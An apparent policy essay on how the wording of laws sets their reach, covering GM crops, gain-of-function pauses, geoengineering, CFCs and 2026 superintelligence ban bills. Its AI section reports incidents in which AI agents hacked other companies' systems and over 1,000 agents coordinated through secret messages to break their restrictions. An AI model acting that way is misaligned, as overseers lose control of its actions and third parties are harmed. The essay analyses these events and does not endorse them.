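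Drought ruined much of Kenya's 2026 harvest, and the country may need to import about two million of the four million tonnes of maize it uses in a year. Sihlobo (2026), in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, points out that the world has plenty of maize, but Kenya's restrictions on GM imports may keep out South Africa's. Kenyans mostly eat white maize, which few countries export, and most of South Africa's crop is GM. The shortage is real, but Sihlobo has an interest in those exports because he is an envoy of the South African government and the chief economist of an agricultural business association.

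### What the delays cost

In 2011, Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that European farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year because they could not grow GM crops where these would be useful. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim argued in 2022 that if Europe had adopted GM crops as widely as the United States, it could have avoided greenhouse gas emissions equal to 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Most of this reduction would come from higher yields in Europe, which would reduce the need to clear land for farming elsewhere.

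Both estimates depend on how much the crops would raise yields. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found that GM crops had often reduced losses to insects, but it found no sign in national data that they had made American yields grow faster. Europe's lost harvests and extra emissions may therefore be smaller than the estimates suggest.

The estimates for poorer countries are more serious because they include deaths. In 2017, Wesseler and colleagues calculated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives if it had introduced insect-resistant maize in 2006. The upper figure is nine times the lower one, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Milling MEA's *Kenyan scientists defend voluntary adoption of Bt maize* cites court submissions that stem borers destroy more than 400,000 tonnes of Kenyan maize a year, about a tenth of what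 the country needs. But a scientist defending the maize in that case said that yields also depend on soil, water and other factors. Leny describes critics who think fertilizer and better soil would help more.

The best-known estimate concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to produce beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill children. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice was delayed. They assumed that it could have been ready for farmers soon after 2000, and they blamed the delay on regulation and opponents of the crop.

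The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute that assumption. The Golden Rice that scientists announced in 2000 contained very little beta-carotene, and a much better version arrived only in 2005. Breeders then struggled to put the trait into local varieties without reducing yields. On their account, much of the delay would have happened even without opposition. Their objection is weaker for recent years, because breeders had a variety ready by the time the Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, and a court revoked that approval in 2024.

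## How a law's wording decides how much it bans

How much a law bans often depends on a few words in a definition. Europe's halt on GM crops applied to any plant that EU law defined as genetically modified, and that definition depended on how breeders had made the plant. Years later, the definition turned out to cover gene-edited plants too, although no new warning or vote had extended it. The scope of a bill on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also depends on its definition.

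### One mutation, three ways to get it

Suppose that changing a single letter of barley's DNA protects the plant against mildew. The change could come about in three ways:

- *Chance.* A cell makes a copying error, and a farmer notices that one plant stays healthy.
- *Radiation.* A breeder exposes thousands of seeds to gamma rays, which cause many random mutations, and selects the plants that resist mildew.
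- *Gene editing.* A scientist uses a tool such as CRISPR to cut the DNA at a chosen place and make the change there.

A law can regulate a product because of the technique used to make it (a process-based trigger) or because of the product's own properties, however it was made (a product-based trigger). Canada comes close to a purely product-based system, since it reviews any plant with a sufficiently new trait. Canada would treat the three barley plants alike, but the EU does not.

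| Origin of the mutation | EU law since 2018 | EU law from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Not a genetically modified organism (GMO) | No change |
| Radiation | A GMO, but exempt from the EU's GMO rules | No change |
| Gene editing | A GMO that needs full approval | Treated like ordinary barley once officials confirm that it qualifies |

Process-based triggers make it clear to scientists whether a law applies to them, because they know which techniques they have used. Regulators also don't have to list every dangerous property in advance, which is difficult when a technology is new. The disadvantage is that harmless and dangerous products made the same way face the same demands.

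A law that regulates plants by how they were made can also be impossible to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they cannot tell how a plant acquired a mutation that might also have arisen naturally. Inspectors who found the mildew-resistant barley in a shipment would have to rely on the seller's paperwork.

### American law is only partly product-based

In 1986, the White House divided GM products among existing agencies, relying on laws about food, drugs, pesticides and plant diseases. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) called these laws "product-specific" because they applied to particular uses. The office hoped the laws would let agencies treat similar products similarly. It regarded the new techniques as an extension of older ones that could produce similar or identical products.

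The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated genetically engineered organisms based partly on how they were made. Developers needed its permission to release or transport an engineered organism that contained DNA from a plant pest (an organism that harms plants). This rule covered many early GM crops because scientists often inserted genes using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. In 2011 the USDA told the lawn-care company Scotts that its herbicide-tolerant bluegrass needed no such permission because the company had used a gene gun and no plant pest DNA, although the grass would have tolerated the herbicide just as well if Scotts had used the bacterium.

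In 2020 the USDA adopted a rule that focused on a plant's properties and exempted some plants that conventional breeders could have produced. Reviews under the rule took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered plants would now "escape any oversight".

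A federal court threw out the 2020 rule in December 2024 because USDA had violated the law on how agencies make rules, and the ruling restored the older trigger. In May 2026, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked the public whether the department should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms. The department said its decades of reviews had not revealed a distinct set of risks from engineered plants.

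The trigger alone therefore doesn't explain why American farmers grow so many more GM crops than Europeans do. The rules that apply afterwards matter at least as much. An American developer can petition the USDA with evidence that a plant poses no greater pest risk than its conventional counterpart. If the department agrees that the plant is not a pest, it must release the plant from regulation because it no longer has authority over it under that law. A European developer has to get past national governments and apply again after ten years.

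### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations wanted a ban on growing and selling certain herbicide-tolerant rapeseed varieties. Breeders had made them by mutagenesis, which causes mutations without inserting foreign DNA. French law exempted mutagenesis from its GMO rules, so the dispute was about whether EU law allowed that exemption.

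The EU's 2001 directive defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material "has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally". It then exempts several techniques, including "mutagenesis", without specifying which kinds. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the judges reasoned in five steps:

1. Radiation, chemicals and gene editing all alter DNA in a way that does not occur naturally, so the resulting plants are GMOs.
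2. Courts must interpret exemptions strictly, and the word "mutagenesis" does not settle how far this one goes.
3. The directive's preamble limits the exemption to techniques with a history of conventional use and "a long safety record".
4. Gene-editing techniques mostly developed after 2001, and their risks might resemble those of inserting foreign genes, because they can have the same effects and produce new varieties much faster.
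5. Exempting gene editing would therefore defeat the directive's purpose and conflict with the precautionary principle.

The French government had argued that any danger from the rapeseed came from the way farmers grew it. For example, herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage farmers to spray more, which leads to resistant weeds. The ruling matched that danger poorly because it covered all gene-edited plants, including the mildew-resistant barley, but exempted herbicide-tolerant rapeseed if breeders had used conventional mutagenesis. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) that individual countries could still regulate the exempt plants.

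Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who grew gene-edited cabbage, told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes other scientists who called the ruling "absurd" or "catastrophic". But the judges had to interpret a text from 2001, and its preamble gave them good reason to read the exemption narrowly. Their fourth step is weaker, because a faster technique may produce more risky plants without making any particular plant riskier.

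The ruling required approval for gene-edited crops but did not prohibit them. However, European governments had allowed farmers to grow so few GM crops that breeders had reason to treat the ruling as nearly a ban.

### The EU's new categories

In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the GMO rules did not suit many gene-edited plants. On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a replacement for those rules, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It covers plants whose DNA scientists have edited at chosen places, or to which they have added DNA from the same species or one it can crossbreed with. It divides these plants into two categories.

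*Category 1* is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. An edit can replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. Scientists can make at most three such edits in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets and barley has two, so wheat's total limit is three times as high. Different conditions apply to longer stretches of DNA from related plants, mainly to stop scientists from interrupting existing genes or creating new combinations of them.

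*Category 2* is for the rest, which remain under GMO law, although the amount of evidence that officials demand can vary with the plant.

The edited barley would easily qualify for category 1. Its developer would have to submit DNA sequences and other evidence, and officials would have 30 working days to check whether it met the criteria. Once they confirmed that it did, the EU's GMO rules would no longer apply to it, except for the ban on its use in organic farming. This is a much easier route to permission than the one ministers blocked after 1998.

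The regulation still isn't fully product-based. Edited microbes and animals stay under the old rules, as do plants with genes from species they can't crossbreed with, however safe those plants are. The numerical limits are also based on how much DNA has changed, which is only a rough guide to danger, because a single changed letter could raise the level of a natural toxin while 30 changes might do nothing important.

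Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticidal substance cannot enter category 1. The regulation's preamble states that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the law still regulates these crops according to how they were made. Rapeseed with a tolerance mutation caused by radiation remains exempt from GMO rules, while edited rapeseed with the same mutation goes into category 2.

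Campaigners think category 1 is too lenient. Luigi Tozzi of Safe Food Advocacy Europe complained of "invisible and undetectable" plants, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). Seed bags will carry a label, but food won't need one, so shoppers will be able to avoid these plants easily only by buying organic food. Vermont's experience with labels suggests that labelling the food might not have alarmed people. Campaigners also fear that patents will strengthen large seed companies, a problem that a safety test can't solve.

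The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but applies only from July 17, 2028. Until then, according to the European Commission, gene-edited plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules, so the 2018 ruling still determines what European breeders can do. The Commission must also write detailed rules on what evidence developers have to submit, and it collected comments on them in September 2026.

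### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. In 2012 two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this way in nature. Other scientists warned that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. In 2014, accidents at federal laboratories contaminated a flu sample with H5N1 and may have exposed staff to anthrax.

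On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). Funders could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

The pause was broader than it first appears because it covered any influenza virus, including mild strains, and counted effects in any mammal. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, for example, so researchers adapt the virus to mice before they test drugs and vaccines. Because the adapted virus is more harmful to mice, the pause covered it, even though it isn't necessarily more harmful to people.

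Other limits kept the pause fairly narrow. The following month, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that the pause did not cover computer models, work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, or ordinary monitoring of flu. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that might be affected. The total reached 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The NIH later made exceptions for ten, five on flu and five on MERS. Privately funded research could continue throughout.

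The pause was due to end when the government adopted a new policy. The government expected this to take less than a year, but it took three years and two months.

A new policy replaced the pause in December 2017. It added a second review before the Department of Health and Human Services could fund work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes that people have made more dangerous and that might spread widely. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the policy's eight criteria, including that projects be scientifically sound and ethically justifiable and that the laboratory be able to respond quickly to an accident.

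The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out a weakness in another criterion, which required that no safer method could answer the question equally well. Researchers who ask whether one particular strain can evolve to spread among ferrets will always meet this criterion, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy exempted surveillance work, even though calling a project surveillance does not make a new strain less dangerous. Wording can therefore make a targeted rule too narrow as well as make a ban too broad.

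### The executive order of May 2025

The 2017 policy drew more criticism after many people came to suspect that Covid-19 had started in a Chinese laboratory. The Biden administration wrote a more detailed replacement, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Until they did, agencies were to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

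| | 2014 pause | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| Which changes counted | More harm or easier spread in mammals, through the air | Any of seven outcomes, including drug resistance, weaker immunity and a change in which hosts a microbe infects |
| Main limit | Researchers could reasonably expect the change | The work could have "significant societal consequences" |
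| How it would end | Adoption of a new policy | Adoption of a new policy |

The 2025 order also ended funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries where the administration considered oversight inadequate.

How much the order bans depends almost entirely on what counts as a significant consequence. Scientists who study tuberculosis often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a new medicine might fail. This produces one of the seven outcomes, and tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so an official could reasonably include it, but another might decide that a strain much like those already in hospitals adds little danger. In the summer of 2025, journalists reported that the NIH had flagged about 40 projects for possible suspension, including tuberculosis studies. The 120-day deadline passed in early September without a new policy.

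Scientists had warned for years about experiments that might start a pandemic. The order's much longer list of outcomes comes more from later biosecurity policies and the political argument over Covid-19 than from the original warning about ferret experiments.

### Balloons, chemtrails and the weather

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The best-known proposal is to release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny reflective droplets.

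In 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman released two balloons in the Mexican state of Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. His start-up, Make Sunsets, later sold "cooling credits" for further releases. The balloons had no instruments to show whether they reached the stratosphere, and several geoengineering researchers criticized the release. In January 2023, a few weeks after the press reported it, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, complaining that the company had given no notice and obtained no consent.

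A few grams of sulphur dioxide could not have harmed anyone. A licensing rule would have dealt with the ministry's complaint, while the announced ban would also stop careful experiments by universities. The ministry had only stated what it intended to do, so how much the ban forbids depends on rules officials would still have to write.

Tennessee's 2024 law prohibits releasing any substance or apparatus into the atmosphere with the "express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida passed a similar law in 2025, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of $100,000. Florida's ban replaced an older, targeted law that had let people apply for a licence to modify the weather.

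These words cover much more than sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere:

- cloud seeding, which some western states use to increase snowfall
- spraying sea salt to make clouds brighter
- research releases of any size, even if they are too small to affect the weather
- arguably, a fruit grower's smoke or heaters for keeping frost off an orchard

The Tennessee and Florida laws apply only to people who are trying to change the weather, so they don't cover many other emissions. Under these laws, a power station can still emit tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and aircraft can still leave condensation trails.

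That last omission is odd, because many supporters of these laws were worried about those trails. Believers in "chemtrails" think that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals. In a 2016 survey by Christine Shearer and colleagues, 76 of 77 atmospheric chemists and geochemists had found no evidence of a secret spraying programme. Tennessee's bill nevertheless began by saying that the federal government might be conducting such experiments. Florida's sponsor, Senator Ileana Garcia, said that legislators regularly received complaints about condensation trails. Her law requires public airports to report aircraft with weather-modification equipment and sets up a system for residents to report suspected activity, which makes sense if legislators think that spraying may already be happening.

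Researchers' proposals also had some influence because they made spraying the sky sound less far-fetched, and a 2023 White House report on research into the idea gave suspicious legislators an official document to cite. But scientists had discussed stratospheric sulphur publicly for decades, and no major experiment was planned in either state. The proposals explain why legislators had heard of geoengineering, while chemtrail beliefs better explain why these two states acted and why Florida wanted airports to file reports. The balloons are enough to explain why Mexico acted.

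### How governments phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened people everywhere, yet governments restricted them in stages. Companies used these cheap, non-flammable chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

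- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The companies that made CFCs disputed Molina and Rowland's warning. DuPont, the largest producer, called for more research but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

In 1978 US regulators banned CFC propellants in nonessential aerosols such as hairspray and deodorant, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or other gases, often at lower cost. The rule exempted some products, including asthma inhalers, and did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, where CFCs had no equally good substitute. The rule was much narrower than the warning, since a CFC molecule damages ozone the same way whether it comes from a spray can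 or a refrigerator.

British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited each country's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Later agreements tightened those limits.

| Agreement | What richer countries had to do about the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze use at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998 |
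| London, 1990 | End production and consumption by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End production and consumption by 1996 |

Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Their deadline for the main CFCs was 2010.

The Montreal Protocol listed substances by chemical formula and gave each a weight based on how much it damages ozone. CFC-12 had a weight of 1 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of CFC-115 counted as 60 tonnes towards a country's limit. This is an unusually exact product-based trigger. The weights let countries choose which chemicals to cut first and gave them a reason to start with the most harmful.

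From 1992, governments could allow CFC production after the deadline only for uses that were necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and that had no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible. Asthma inhalers qualified until companies had developed replacements. American pharmacies stopped selling the most common CFC inhaler at the end of 2008.

The protocol also requires governments to review their controls at least every four years in light of new evidence. Member states can tighten the schedule for a listed substance without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. These reviews were essential, because the cuts agreed in 1987 would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. The phase-out eventually became nearly as broad as an immediate ban, but industry had time to find substitutes.

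DuPont changed its position gradually. It scaled back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and in 1986 it endorsed international limits. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

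James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont also saw a chance to profit, because regulation would create a market for more expensive substitutes that the company was well placed to supply. This helps explain why DuPont accepted international limits, which would bind its foreign competitors too. The timing of the 1988 decision suggests that the new evidence also mattered. DuPont committed to a phase-out only after governments had signed the treaty.

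## AI companies' warnings and the bans proposed after them

The heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly since 2023 that their technology could endanger humanity's survival, whereas DuPont disputed the evidence against CFCs for years. AI should therefore be the clearest example if developers' warnings cause overbroad bans. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, but they had started work on both bans before that month's best-known warnings from inside the industry.

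### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't quickly agree to pause. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No major company paused, and no government forced one to. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks that spring, but over privacy concerns.

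In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published the next warning, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. This time the three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed. The statement proposed no law, and it was vague enough for legislators to cite in support of almost any restriction.

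The American and British governments did very little in response to the warnings. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Britain set up an institute to test models. For three years after the heads of the main companies warned that AI could cause human extinction, neither country came close to banning advanced AI. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that developers' warnings cause bans.

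In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

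### The order of events in September 2026

British politicians were discussing a halt months before September. On January 8, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable. He was responding to a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous AI that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

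Several security incidents followed over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI systems had hacked into other companies' computers. In the most alarming case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. They coordinated to break the restrictions OpenAI had placed on them, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

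That account comes from *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. In it, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their forthcoming ban |
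| September 7 | ControlAI publishes its draft of a British ban |
| September 8 | The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces the British bill |
| September 9 | News outlets report Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic |
| September 11 | More than 70 British MPs and peers ask the prime minister to support the bill |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower development, and rival executives endorse it |
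| September 23 | Sanders and Casar release their bill |

Dating the American bill from its release on September 23 could give the false impression that Amodei's essay prompted it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* dated the bill too early, reporting on September 3 that Sanders had already introduced it, although his press release called it forthcoming. By September 8, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was describing efforts to pass such bans in both countries.

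Coxon had worked at Anthropic for three years. He said that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", and he gave up his shares in the company to leave (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that about 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI follow human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

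Coxon's resignation on grounds of conscience, with a senior colleague agreeing in public, is the kind of event that Kasperson and colleagues expected to amplify fear. But Coxon, like the General Electric engineers in 1976, spoke out after others had already proposed the restriction.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had become good enough at AI research to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

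He made three requests:

1. Every leading company should let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this immediately and asked governments to require it of its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
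3. Democratic governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from such weak models. He argued that with current models, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

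Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, which Axios reported under the headline "AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes". The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on* (2026) described a call for a "global slowdown". This was a reasonable summary, since Amodei wanted slower progress and international coordination. But braking can also mean stopping, and less than two weeks later *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) used the quotation "You hit the brakes" to introduce a bill that would stop advanced development. Anyone who read only the headlines could have thought that the executives and the senator wanted the same thing.

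### The Sanders and Casar bill

The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. In their official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways:

- a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to have them
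- a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government

The second definition fits the warnings closely. The first doesn't mention danger, and it might cover products that companies already sell. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". If an official decided that programming, mathematics and translation counted as a broad range, the permanent ban could apply to today's leading models.

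The released bill may be narrower than the summary. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report based on an early copy of the bill, describes a system that "exceeds" human ability and doesn't mention one that matches it. A system as good as an average office worker at most tasks would meet the summary's definition but not the one in the report.

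According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to modify their own functions or to deceive humans. The deception criterion is very easy to meet, because an AI that can bluff at poker can deceive people. Unless the bill sets a threshold, this provision could cover almost any capable chatbot.

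The pause would lead to a targeted rule. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

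But AI companies could do nothing to end the pause sooner, just as a Californian utility can't persuade the federal government to approve a way to dispose of nuclear waste. The pause could also last longer than planned, as the one on gain-of-function research did, even though officials didn't have to create a department first in that case.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

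The permanent ban has no expiry date, and the summary mentions no review or way to get permission. This makes it stricter than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 proposal, which would have let scientists and the public agree to lift the prohibition. Such a strict ban is easier to defend for systems that could overpower humanity. As with mirror life, the first successful experiment might be impossible to undo, so a company could not safely build such a system to find out whether it was dangerous. That argument doesn't apply to an AI that matches human ability at tasks such as accounting and translation.

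Some AI company employees wanted the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees asked for a broad ban directly, so Congress would not be misunderstanding their warnings if it passed one. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

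The bill has little chance in a Congress that Republicans control. On the day of its release it didn't yet have a number.

### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill that Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Before introducing it, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that Nobel Prize winners, leading scientists and "even the CEOs of AI companies" had warned of extinction.

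The full text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the country's security because it can subvert or overpower the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A brilliant medical AI without those abilities would be legal under it, but the American summary's first definition might cover that AI if it were good at enough other things.

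The bill's list of crimes extends much further than this definition. It would be an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to do work designed to "facilitate" superintelligence. That includes work meant to improve an AI's ability to do any of the following without meaningful human direction:

- break into computer systems
- manipulate people into seriously harmful actions
- acquire money or other financial resources
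- develop dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

Suppose a security firm trains an AI to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, to find and fix weaknesses. The AI could also break into other people's networks. The bill specifically rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or was part of research for another purpose, so the firm's engineers could face prosecution. Companies that defend hospitals and banks would lose the tool, while criminals abroad could still build it.

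The bill also makes it a crime to automate AI research, which means enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of the research while choosing goals or methods that no person has approved in advance at each stage. A prosecutor would have to show that success would make superintelligence significantly more likely, which should protect someone who automates the design of a spam filter. This provision addresses the danger that Amodei named first in his essay. He wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", while the bill would make it punishable by prison.

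Other parts of the bill resemble careful, targeted rules. The home secretary would have to set precautions for AI developers in proportion to the risk, show Parliament evidence that they restricted no more than the threat required, and review that evidence at least every six months. Emergency orders would expire after six months unless renewed, and the home secretary would have to consider less restrictive measures first. These requirements are close to the European Commission's guidelines on precaution, but they don't apply to the criminal bans, which have no end date or review.

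Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government opposes the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service signed the letter asking him to support it and also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The bill has not become law, and Parliament scheduled the next debate on it for November 13. *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) points out that bills from individual MPs usually fail without government support, and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

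Sobel supports ordinary regulation as well as a ban. Six days after he introduced the bill, he presented the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) as the committee's chair. He called for a single AI regulator and for proportionate rules that target the riskiest uses. In October, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Later that month Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, called in the Commons for an international agreement and restrictions on superintelligence (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026). He was due to lead a November debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced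 AI*, 2026).

### More targeted proposals

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits were too large to give up, and that it could be built safely. He proposed legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set speed limits to stop recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and would pace the development of the most advanced AI.

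By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

- The *FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
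- The *MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models harmed third parties in ways that nobody intended, and would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

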